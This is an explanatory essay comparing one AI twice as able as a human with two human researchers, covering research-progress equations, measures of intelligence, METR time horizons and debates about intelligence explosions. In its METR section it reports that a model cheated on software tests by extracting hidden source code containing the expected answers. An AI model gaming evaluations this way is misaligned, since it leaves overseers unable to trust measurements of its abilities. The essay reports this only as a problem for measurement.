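# Whether a system twice as intelligent as a human can make more than twice the research progress of two humans

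## The question: one better researcher or two ordinary ones

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on how much research AI systems will be able to do, especially on AI itself. The companies that build these systems already give them part of that work. Anthropic, one of the largest, reports that by August 2026 its AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If such systems become somewhat better at research than the people around them, how much faster will research go?

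A common way to estimate an AI's contribution to research is to treat it as some number of extra people and add them to the existing researchers. This works only if a better researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, and if that number is known. The simplest version of the problem compares one system, twice as able as a person, with two people of ordinary ability.

In this comparison, "ability" means how well a single researcher, human or AI, does research. "Headcount" means the number of researchers, or copies of an AI, working at the same time. "Research progress" means the rate at which a field's technology or knowledge improves, which can be zero even as papers, code and working hours increase.

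### The claim and the counterexample

One argument holds that an AI twice as able as a person can do about as much research as two people. On this view, there are enough people to match the AI, and adding it to a field that employs thousands speeds the field up about as much as two new hires would. A system ten times as able is equivalent to ten hires, which is still a small addition to a field of that size.

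People make this argument in conversation, and the wording about two humans has no established author. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar argument without endorsing it, in which any single AI is insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion humans. On this view, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and inventing AIs equal to humans would not change that. Yudkowsky attributes the rough view to the economist Robin Hanson and adds that Hanson has not confirmed the description.

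The position Yudkowsky describes concerns AIs at about the human level. Extending it to AIs above that level requires some way to convert ability into a number of people, and the claim assumes the simplest rate, that a system with twice the ability is worth two people. Someone can reject that rate and still think humanity has the upper hand over a single system. If doubled ability were worth fifty people, a field of thousands of researchers would still make more progress than one such system. But adding that system would matter far more than adding an ordinary researcher or two, and a few hundred copies of it would make more progress than the field.

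The usual reply cites the "10x engineer", a term software companies use. *How AI Can Make You a 10x Professional*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines this as someone who purportedly has ten times the impact of the average engineer. Nobody supposes that such an engineer is ten times as intelligent as the average one. If a moderate advantage in ability can produce a tenfold advantage in output, then equating someone of twice the ability with two people greatly underestimates their output.

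The word "purportedly" matters in that definition, and the studies of programmers behind the idea need separate treatment. Even if the example is accurate, it may not carry over to research. According to the same letter, the gap between best and average has a ceiling in many jobs. For example, a supermarket clerk cannot scan groceries fast enough to get customers out ten times sooner, and the best doctor cannot make patients heal ten times faster. Whether research has such a ceiling is part of the dispute. The example also requires a measure of ability other than output. If output is the only evidence of ability, an engineer who produces ten times as much is by definition ten times as able, and the example no longer shows that output grows faster than ability.

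*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the Second Thoughts blog, offers a reason why output would grow faster than ability in the engineer example. If a worker's plan for a project has twice as many steps as necessary, and the worker also takes twice as long over each step, the project takes four times as long. A colleague who is twice as good at both planning and carrying out the plan is therefore four times as productive.

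### Good's argument, and why forecasters count researchers

The background to the dispute is an argument by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. (Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the passage with the proviso that often goes missing: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep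 it under control.)

Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual. It leaves open how the machine compares with a group of people who divide the work, whether there are two of them or a hundred thousand. Good's argument also leaves open how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. If the improvements keep shrinking, every step of the argument can hold without an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

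Yudkowsky recasts this as a question about rates of return on thinking. In his most pessimistic scenario, results grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. Engineers build an AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies of it accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In such a world, neither better researchers nor more of them would add much progress.

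To turn arguments like these into dates and speeds, forecasters need an equation. Economists' equations for innovation take an amount of research labour as their input, so AI has to enter as labour too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add human and AI thinking into a single total of "cognitive labour". They say that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the AI part of the total grows more than 500 times faster than the human part. Once the AI part is about as large as the human part, the growth rate of the total jumps. This simple and rather powerful argument assumes that human and AI labour can be measured in the same unit.

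Chan and colleagues calculate how many human researchers OpenAI's computers could match. They estimate that the computers can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, where a token is the fragment of text a language model produces at each step. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes AI systems that have reached expert level and cost about as much to run as current ones. Because it counts copies, the total would rise if the systems became cheaper to run, but not if they thought better than an expert.

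For better systems, Chan and colleagues also assume that the number of "effective researchers" rises in proportion to the gain in capability. This number counts a better or faster researcher as several standard ones. The assumption is close to the exchange rate in the claim, but they use it for convenience and call it "potentially questionable". They add that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to substitute for one genius, in which case greater capability would add more than the proportional rule allows.

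### The growth equation

The equation itself is short. In the form that Chan and colleagues use:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves, which is research progress as defined above. E is the number of effective researchers. The exponent β describes whether new ideas get harder or easier to find as the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort adds to progress at a given moment. For simplicity, the equation leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

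One able researcher and two ordinary ones start from the same state of the field, so A and β affect them equally and cancel in the comparison. Progress is then proportional to E^λ. If one ordinary person makes one unit of progress, two make 2^λ units.

When λ is 1, two people make twice the progress of one. When λ is below 1, they make less than twice, because they repeat some of each other's work or because part of it has to wait until another part is finished. Economists often call λ the duplication exponent for this reason. A value above 1 would mean that two people make more than twice the progress of one. Chan and colleagues get 1.40 by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. The evidence on λ is limited and conflicting, so it is better to make the comparison with several values than to pick one.

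### Beating the pair and doubling the pair

People who ask whether a doubly intelligent AI could "do more than two humans" may be asking whether it would make more progress than two people ("beating the pair"), or whether it would make more than twice as much progress as two people ("doubling the pair"), which is much harder.

Two people together make 2^λ times the research progress of one. The system must therefore make more than 2^λ times one person's progress to beat the pair, and more than 2 × 2^λ times to make more than twice the pair's progress. If λ is 0.75, for example, these thresholds are about 1.68 and 3.36.

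| λ | To beat the pair, more than | To double the pair, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.40 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

All the thresholds are multiples of what one ordinary person achieves.

Suppose that output is proportional to ability, so that a system twice as able as a person makes exactly twice one person's progress. It makes more progress than two people when λ is below 1, because the two get in each other's way. It makes the same progress when λ is 1 and less when λ is above 1. But it can't make twice the pair's progress at any positive λ, because that threshold is always more than twice one person's progress. To pass the threshold, a system must turn doubled ability into more than doubled progress, and at λ = 1 into more than quadrupled progress. The faster worker in *Intermediate Superintelligence*, who completes four times as many projects,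 would make more than twice the pair's progress at λ = 0.75 but exactly twice at λ = 1.

The results change if we convert the AI into effective researchers before calculating progress. If the system counts as two effective researchers, it makes 2^λ units of progress, the same as the pair, whatever λ is. This tie follows from the conversion, so it cannot count as evidence for the claim. To make twice the pair's progress, the system would have to be worth four effective researchers at λ = 1, about five at 0.75 and eight at 0.5. A low λ therefore hurts the AI under this method, although it helped in the table.

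The table seems the fairer treatment, at least for a single system. One reason λ is below 1 is that people unknowingly repeat each other's work, and a system working alone has nobody else's work to repeat. Measuring its ability in effective researchers makes it easy to apply the penalty for duplication by mistake. Another reason is that researchers have to wait, for instance for an experiment to finish, and a single researcher has to wait too, however able. How much of the penalty the AI avoids depends on how much comes from duplication and how much from waiting.

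These figures illustrate how the thresholds move, but they don't predict what any actual pair would do. Researchers estimate λ for whole fields, over years, from rough stand-ins for effort such as the number of people who published papers in the field. Two colleagues in one office can agree on who will try which idea and may duplicate nothing, but ten thousand strangers can't coordinate that way. An exponent that fits a whole field may therefore be badly wrong for a pair.

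### What the answer depends on

The comparison needs three quantities. The first is the factor by which a researcher's progress rises when their ability doubles. Under the claim, this factor is 2. The example of the exceptional engineer suggests that it is larger, but only for some kinds of work, and nobody can measure it until "twice as able" is defined independently of output.

Doubling the headcount multiplies progress by 2^λ, and this factor matters as much as the first. Arguments for the power of a better researcher are often really arguments that additional researchers add little. Yudkowsky thinks they do add little in the sciences, where he considers an extra decade worth far more than extra people. If he is right, even a system with no remarkable gift could easily beat the pair.

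The remaining quantity is the limit that applies to both. AI researchers test their ideas on computers, and *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a model in which a fixed amount of computing power caps the pace of progress, no matter how many AI researchers there are, how smart they are or how quickly they think. Suppose a laboratory's computers cap progress at three times what one person achieves there, and λ is 1, so two people make twice the progress of one. The pair is still under the cap. To make more than twice the pair's progress, a single researcher would have to make more than four times the progress of one person, which is above the cap and so impossible in that laboratory at any level of ability.

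## What "twice as intelligent" could mean

Measuring how much a doubling of ability adds to research progress requires knowing when ability has doubled. The best-known measures of intelligence can't show this because they lack a true zero. Weight has one, so an 80-kilogram adult weighs twice as much as a 40-kilogram child, and this stays true in pounds because zero means no weight in either unit. "Twice" is meaningful for speed, money, hours and the number of tasks someone completes for the same reason.

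### IQ, Elo ratings and the Epoch index

An IQ score expresses a rank. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people, work out what share of the sample each person outperforms, and convert that share into a position on a bell curve. By convention, the average is 100 and 15 points make one standard deviation, a measure of spread. A score of 115 is therefore higher than about 84% of people's scores.

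Ratios between IQ scores depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A score of 140 is twice a score of 70, but if test makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. An IQ of zero would be a position very far down the curve, not an absence of intelligence. Doubling the average score, to 200, gives a rank that about one person in 76 billion would hold, and only about eight billion people are alive. That rank doesn't measure how much research an AI could do. Counting correct answers doesn't help much either. The count has a true zero, but adding thirty easy questions to the test would shrink the ratio between any two people's scores.

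Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a firmer meaning because they predict results. If D is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected odds are:

odds = 10^(D/400)

An Elo gap of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, so over eleven games the stronger player should take about ten points, with a draw counting as half. The odds depend on the difference between the ratings, not their ratio, so they are the same for 1,200 against 800 as for 2,800 against 2,400. A player with twice the opponent's rating has odds of 10 to 1 if the ratings are 800 and 400, but more than 3,000 to 1 if they are 2,800 and 1,400. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change the ratios without changing any of the predictions.

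"Twice as good" could instead mean having 2 to 1 odds of winning, which makes a player about 120 points stronger than the opponent. These odds are a real ratio of the players' chances of winning, but they don't measure how many weaker players it would take to match the stronger one.

The same games can support different conclusions depending on whether gains are measured in points or odds. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo ratings at chess and Go. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, and he invites opponents to name a plausible metric that shows exponential gains. But an Elo rating is logarithmic in the odds, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. The chess results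 therefore can't show by themselves whether intelligence grew quickly or slowly. This hardly refutes Thorstad, since odds are no truer a measure of intelligence than points, and his other examples (protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoirs) don't involve Elo.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI makes by combining AI models' results on many tests into one number, has no true zero either. The position of zero and the size of a point are conventions, so a model with double the score of another isn't twice as capable in any useful sense. Comparing rates of change is more defensible, as it is with temperature. A room can warm twice as fast today as yesterday, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, although 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

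*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes a comparison of this kind. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The first figure compares rates of growth and the second compares employees' productivity, so neither means that one model is 1.9 or 12 times as able as another. Outsiders can't easily check how the two figures are related, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR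 found most informative.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom is describing systems far beyond people, but the same division applies to a system twice as intelligent as a human, and the answer to this report's question is different for each form.

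A mind that runs at twice human speed does two people's work without having to divide it. This matters when a project contains serial steps, which must wait for the result of an earlier step. If a project needs twelve weeks of one person's thinking, eight of them serial and four that people can share out, two people finish in ten weeks, with eight for the serial part and two for the rest. The fast mind finishes in six weeks, four weeks sooner. That gap would grow to six weeks if the whole project were serial, and shrink to zero if people could share out all of it.

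So a mind working at double speed makes between one and two times as much progress as the pair. It could make more than twice as much only if the second person slowed the first down. Time spent waiting narrows the fast mind's advantage. If the same project also includes four weeks of waiting for an experiment to run, the pair takes fourteen weeks and the fast mind ten.

Richard Loosemore, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011, with Ben Goertzel), regards speed as the more dependable route to greater intelligence, because engineers have long been making hardware faster, whereas improving the "depth of thought" may run into limits that nobody yet understands. Current AI systems are already typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

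If "twice as intelligent" describes a collective twice the size of one person, the system is just two people and makes the same progress as two people. A collective usually needs more than two people to be twice as productive as one person. It needs about 2.5 people if the duplication exponent λ is 0.75, and four if λ is 0.5.

Organising a group also takes work that a single mind avoids. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Peter Sunehag (2026) points out that a collective can outperform each of its members and still need more total work than one system with their combined resources. Some of the extra work goes into setting up and running the organisation. One system with two people's resources might therefore do more than two people, even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

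Only quality leaves the question open, because neither hours nor headcount supplies the unit. Sunehag offers a way to compare minds without one. He defines a system's "grasp" as the performance it can reach with each possible amount of work, while the outside information available to it stays fixed. One system's grasp dominates another's if it can match everything the other achieves with no more work. A chess expert, for example, understands almost at once a position that a novice has to calculate at length. (The AI researcher François Chollet likewise treats intelligence as a conversion ratio, in his case from experience into skill.)

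Work has a true zero, so this approach allows ratios, but it gives a separate one for each level of performance. A better researcher might solve a routine problem with half the work an ordinary one needs and a harder problem with a tenth of it. The ordinary researcher may never solve some problems, and for these no ratio exists. The better researcher would then be "twice as intelligent" only on the routine problems. Sometimes two systems can't even be ranked. Sunehag notes that one chess engine may play better with little computation while another gains more from a large budget, so neither is better at every budget.

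### METR's time horizon

The most widely used candidate for a scale with meaningful ratios is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate this horizon, METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

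If a model's horizon doubles from two hours to four, METR expects it to succeed at four-hour tasks as often as it used to succeed at two-hour ones. That doesn't mean the model has to work for four hours or that it produces twice as much research. METR explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could take one problem each. Research output depends heavily on how many tasks get done, which the horizon doesn't measure. If its AI's horizon went from eight hours to sixteen, a laboratory that needed help with sixteen-hour tasks could gain a great deal, but one that had only one-hour tasks would gain little.

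The 50% threshold also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80% reliability were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. Both grew at a similar rate, with the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

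Estimates of the growth rate also depend on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and re-estimated 14 models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR warns against reading the horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The human times correspond to someone new to a project, such as a new hire, and an experienced member of staff would often be quicker. This wouldn't affect ratios between horizons if newcomers always took, say, three times as long, but it would if the gap widened with longer tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the unrealistic tasks and to the small,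 biased sample of people behind the human times.

Measurements inside companies support the worry about realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. (The rate can double only once more, because it can't exceed 100%.) Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can do. A 46% success rate at two to four hours suggests a horizon of a few hours, whereas METR had estimated 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The gap is large, but realism may not explain all of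 it, because the models and tasks differ.

The recent estimates are too imprecise to detect a doubling. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

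The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less reliable. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these values robust. Because the estimate changes by a factor of about 24 depending on how the cheating is scored, it cannot show whether this model's horizon is twice another's.

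METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new task suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A doubled time horizon on coding tasks is therefore little evidence of progress on work that calls for judgment, such as choosing what to investigate, which is a large part of research.

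METR has also tried measuring in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one-percent gain in speed, but calls that figure very uncertain. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure is closer to research progress than task length is, because it starts from an actual improvement in the technology. But it also depends on prices, so an AI's horizon would rise if the computing it uses became cheaper, even if the AI were no better at research.

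### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Under some definitions of "twice as intelligent", such as producing twice as much research as one person, the answer follows from the definition, without any evidence about how ability affects research.

Defining intelligence by the time horizon favours the AI. METR's tasks can't be trivially split up, so two people may not manage much longer tasks than one. A system with twice the horizon would then beat them easily, mostly because METR chose to leave out work that people can share.

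Writers can also easily slip from one definition to another in the middle of an argument. Thorstad finds this in Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis, which points to the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent machines. If the example is instead about design ability, the main evidence of Turing's ability is the designs themselves, which suggest that his advantage was large. The example then no longer shows a small difference in ability leading to a large difference in results.

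Loosemore and Goertzel use multiples of human intelligence loosely. They write 1H for the human level, and 100H or 1,000H for systems that discover and invent 100 or 1,000 times as fast as humans now do. Some of their examples compare the system with one person, such as a 1,000H AI scientist that might go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Others compare it with all of humanity, such as the prospect that 1,000H might bring the next thousand years of science in one year. A 2H system equals two people working without duplication if H is one person's rate of discovery, but it discovers twice as much as all the world's scientists together if H is humanity's rate.

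Both authors admit that no measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and usable beyond the human range. They think this weakens their argument only a little, because an intelligence explosion is a qualitative idea. They need only the possibility of systems as far beyond people as people are beyond mice or cockroaches, and they don't need to measure that gap.

Thorstad objects to the quantitative conclusions people draw from such talk. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. He argues that anyone who accepts a figure like that has to say what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it should proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent systems. Claims about accelerating growth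 have a similar problem. Growth is usually understood in relative terms, so a rise from 1 to 2 units counts as the same growth as a rise from 2 to 4. If the scale has no true zero, the two rises are no longer equal once the zero is moved.

The objection seems right, but it weakens Loosemore and Goertzel's argument less than it weakens the comparison with two people. Their conclusion would hold almost as well at 300H as at 1,000H. But if "twice as intelligent" could mean anything from one to four times a person's progress, then at λ = 0.75 the system might make less progress than two people or more than twice as much.

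## The argument that collective human effort sets the limit

Writers who doubt that one AI could add much to research tend to compare it with all of humanity, not with two people. They argue that thousands of researchers, large companies and centuries of accumulated knowledge already achieve what no individual could, so a somewhat better mind should make only a modest difference to the total. Some base this on the number of people involved, some credit civilisation rather than its individual members, and some think intelligence has a ceiling not far above the best humans.

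### Companies that already improve themselves

Ramez Naam argued from numbers in 2010, in a passage that Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes at length and agrees with. In Naam's view, intelligences greater than any person's already exist, and they consist of people working together with software and large stores of knowledge. One example is the chip maker Intel, which has many hundreds of people working on each chip design. Its designers use computers that contain its chips, so a faster chip allows better simulations and lets software take over more of the design work, which helps Intel make the next chip faster still. Intel is thus a superintelligence that improves itself, but it hasn't run away. Growth at Intel, Google and most large technology companies slowed in percentage terms as they got bigger. (Naam used the example again in 2014, in a guest post that SelfAwarePatterns'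 *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) discusses.)

Applied to a new AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Groups of people with computers are already more intelligent than any individual.
2. These groups improve their own tools, and the improvement has not run away.
3. A new AI would join such groups as one more contributor.
4. So a new AI would add a little to their progress, and the progress still wouldn't run away.

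Vinding makes the same point about the companies themselves. Even Intel contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on the rest of it. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, he argues, hardware and energy would soon limit progress. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

The slowing growth of these companies is weak evidence about research. A company's revenue and staff numbers can level off because it has run out of new customers, even while its technology keeps improving. Transistor counts, for example, doubled about every two years for half a century. That growth was steady rather than explosive, which fits Naam's conclusion, but it doesn't show the slowdown that the company figures suggest. Intel is also a poor model of the process Good described. A faster chip gives Intel's engineers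 better tools but doesn't make them smarter, whereas improving an AI that does research also improves the researcher.

Anthropic is a closer parallel, because AI already does part of its research. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a Noahpinion post by the economics writer Noah Smith, METR guesses from unpublished company data that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Both could be right if AI speeds up research for a while but the speed-up fades as improvements get harder to find.

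Naam has also argued that there would be no runaway even if the AI started out more intelligent than the entire team that built it. In his example, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as that team could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2.) Gwern replies that this makes no sense, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor just by copying itself.

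The example also doesn't account for the fact that the team built something twice as intelligent as itself. Under the same rule and in the same amount of time, a designer with twice the team's ability should get 1.41 times as far as the team did, to about 2.8 times the team's intelligence. The next two generations would reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would approach 4 without passing it. Naam reports in a follow-up post that growth also levelled off under almost every non-linear difficulty a reader tried. But the process still leads to a system nearly four times as intelligent as the whole team, so the absence of an explosion doesn't show that a better researcher adds little.

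### An AI that becomes a crowd

The weakest premise is that a new AI would join as one more contributor. Crivello points out in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that nobody is talking about making only one. Once the first such AI exists, its makers could make a million more almost instantly, which nobody can do with a very smart person. Smith argues similarly on his blog Noahpinion that birth rates fix the number of human minds, while anyone with the money can build more data centres. Computing power limits the number of copies, but that limit can rise within a few years. An AI that its owners can copy is potentially a collective itself, so humans would no longer be the only ones with the advantage of numbers.

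In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepts that companies could run huge numbers of copies of an AI. He argues that adding copies mostly gets problems solved sooner, and soon does little to help solve harder ones. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

This is hard to reconcile with his argument about Intel. If extra minds working in parallel add so little, then a thousand researchers achieve far less than a thousand times what one does, and a better mind has less to match. Naam could answer that people bring different training and experience to a problem, while copies of one model all bring the same. That would be a reasonable defence, but it attributes humanity's advantage to the variety of people working on a problem, whereas his original argument relied on how many there are.

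### Civilisation as the inventor

In his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, François Chollet puts more weight on the knowledge and tools people inherit than on the number of people. He writes that a smart human raised in the jungle is only a hairless ape, and that scientists make discoveries because they have books, computers, mathematics and one another. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

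Chollet observes that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed, on its own, an intelligence greater than itself. He infers that no single brain can. If superhuman AI arrives, he argues, civilisation as a whole will have built it, and the AI, working alone, will be no more able than a person to design an intelligence greater than itself. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that systems can improve themselves, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

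*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) applies the same idea to history, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could run the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so in practice the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

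The economist Glen Weyl holds a similar view. In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and gave corporations, democracies and religions as examples. He also described Japan's Kaizen system of factory management, which helped workers improve their own steps by giving them carefully chosen information about the wider production process. The gain in this example comes from better information, so adding a second person wouldn't be enough to produce it.

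This argument does not make humans the limit, because AI systems can also be part of the collective. Evans and colleagues expect the next collective to include eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, eventually trillions. An agent with a complex task could split into copies, give each copy part of the task and combine the results. In an earlier study, they found that AI models that reason at length before answering produced internal debates between several points of view, and that amplifying these debates improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. If one system can supply some of the benefits of a group, treating it as a single mind underestimates it. However, all the points of view inside one model come from the same training, so they may share mistakes that two independent people would catch.

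In his reply, Yudkowsky objects to inferring the limits of a single AI from what civilisation has achieved. He says this inference needs the general premise that when human civilisation puts a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get significantly further on its own. He calls this premise obviously false, and cites the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. People had built up their knowledge of Go over a vast number of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero used none of them and taught itself in three days to play far better than any human. Someone who thinks the premise is false for Go but true for designing AI has to explain the difference.

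A Go program can easily find out who won each practice game, whereas AI researchers have to run expensive experiments. That could hold back a single AI a great deal, but the limit would come from the experiments and would apply to two people as well.

Chollet also argues that if individual intelligence were the deciding factor, people with very high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and have extraordinary control over their surroundings, and he says they don't. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from their differences about what a much larger or faster mind could do. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but humans still reached the Moon. This is a good answer for systems far more capable than people, but it is less helpful for a system only twice as able as an ordinary person, because some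 people may already be that able. The record of exceptional people is some of the best evidence available about such a system.

Crivello instead concludes from that record that civilisation moves about as fast as its fastest member, since one person's discovery advances the frontier for everybody. Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, while many physicists had tenure, more time, better access to ideas and sometimes whole laboratories. Newton did much of his work on gravity and calculus in the countryside, where he had gone to avoid the plague. Crivello argues that if inherited knowledge and good circumstances mattered most, people with more of both should have made these discoveries first.

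This claim is too strong, because Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin. Without the person who got there first, others would often have made the same discovery later, so the exceptional person's contribution is the time saved. The examples don't show how long the delay would have been, or how many ordinary researchers it would have taken to avoid it.

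Inherited knowledge also matters less in a comparison with two people than in Chollet's argument. The pair needs it too, since two people raised in the jungle wouldn't discover much more than one. Both the pair and the AI can draw on the same mathematics, libraries and computers, and the comparison concerns only what each adds. Even if Chollet is right that civilisation contributes far more to any invention than the inventor does, one inventor could still contribute ten times as much as another.

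### A ceiling just above the best humans

In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Chollet makes a different argument, that intelligence itself is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly spherical can't improve much. Chollet thinks smart humans are close to the bound but not at it. He says machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but that people can get most of these from external tools. If he is right, even the best possible AI would be only slightly better than the best humans with good tools.

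Smith similarly suggested that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as judgement and finding patterns in sparse data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom he quotes, think that chess is unusual in leaving so much room above human performance. In forecasting elections, for example, they believe that most of the remaining error is unavoidable and that trained people, particularly in teams, are already near the limit. In the Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is presumably finite, like temperature and speed, and asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. But a lack of such evidence doesn't show that humans are close to it.

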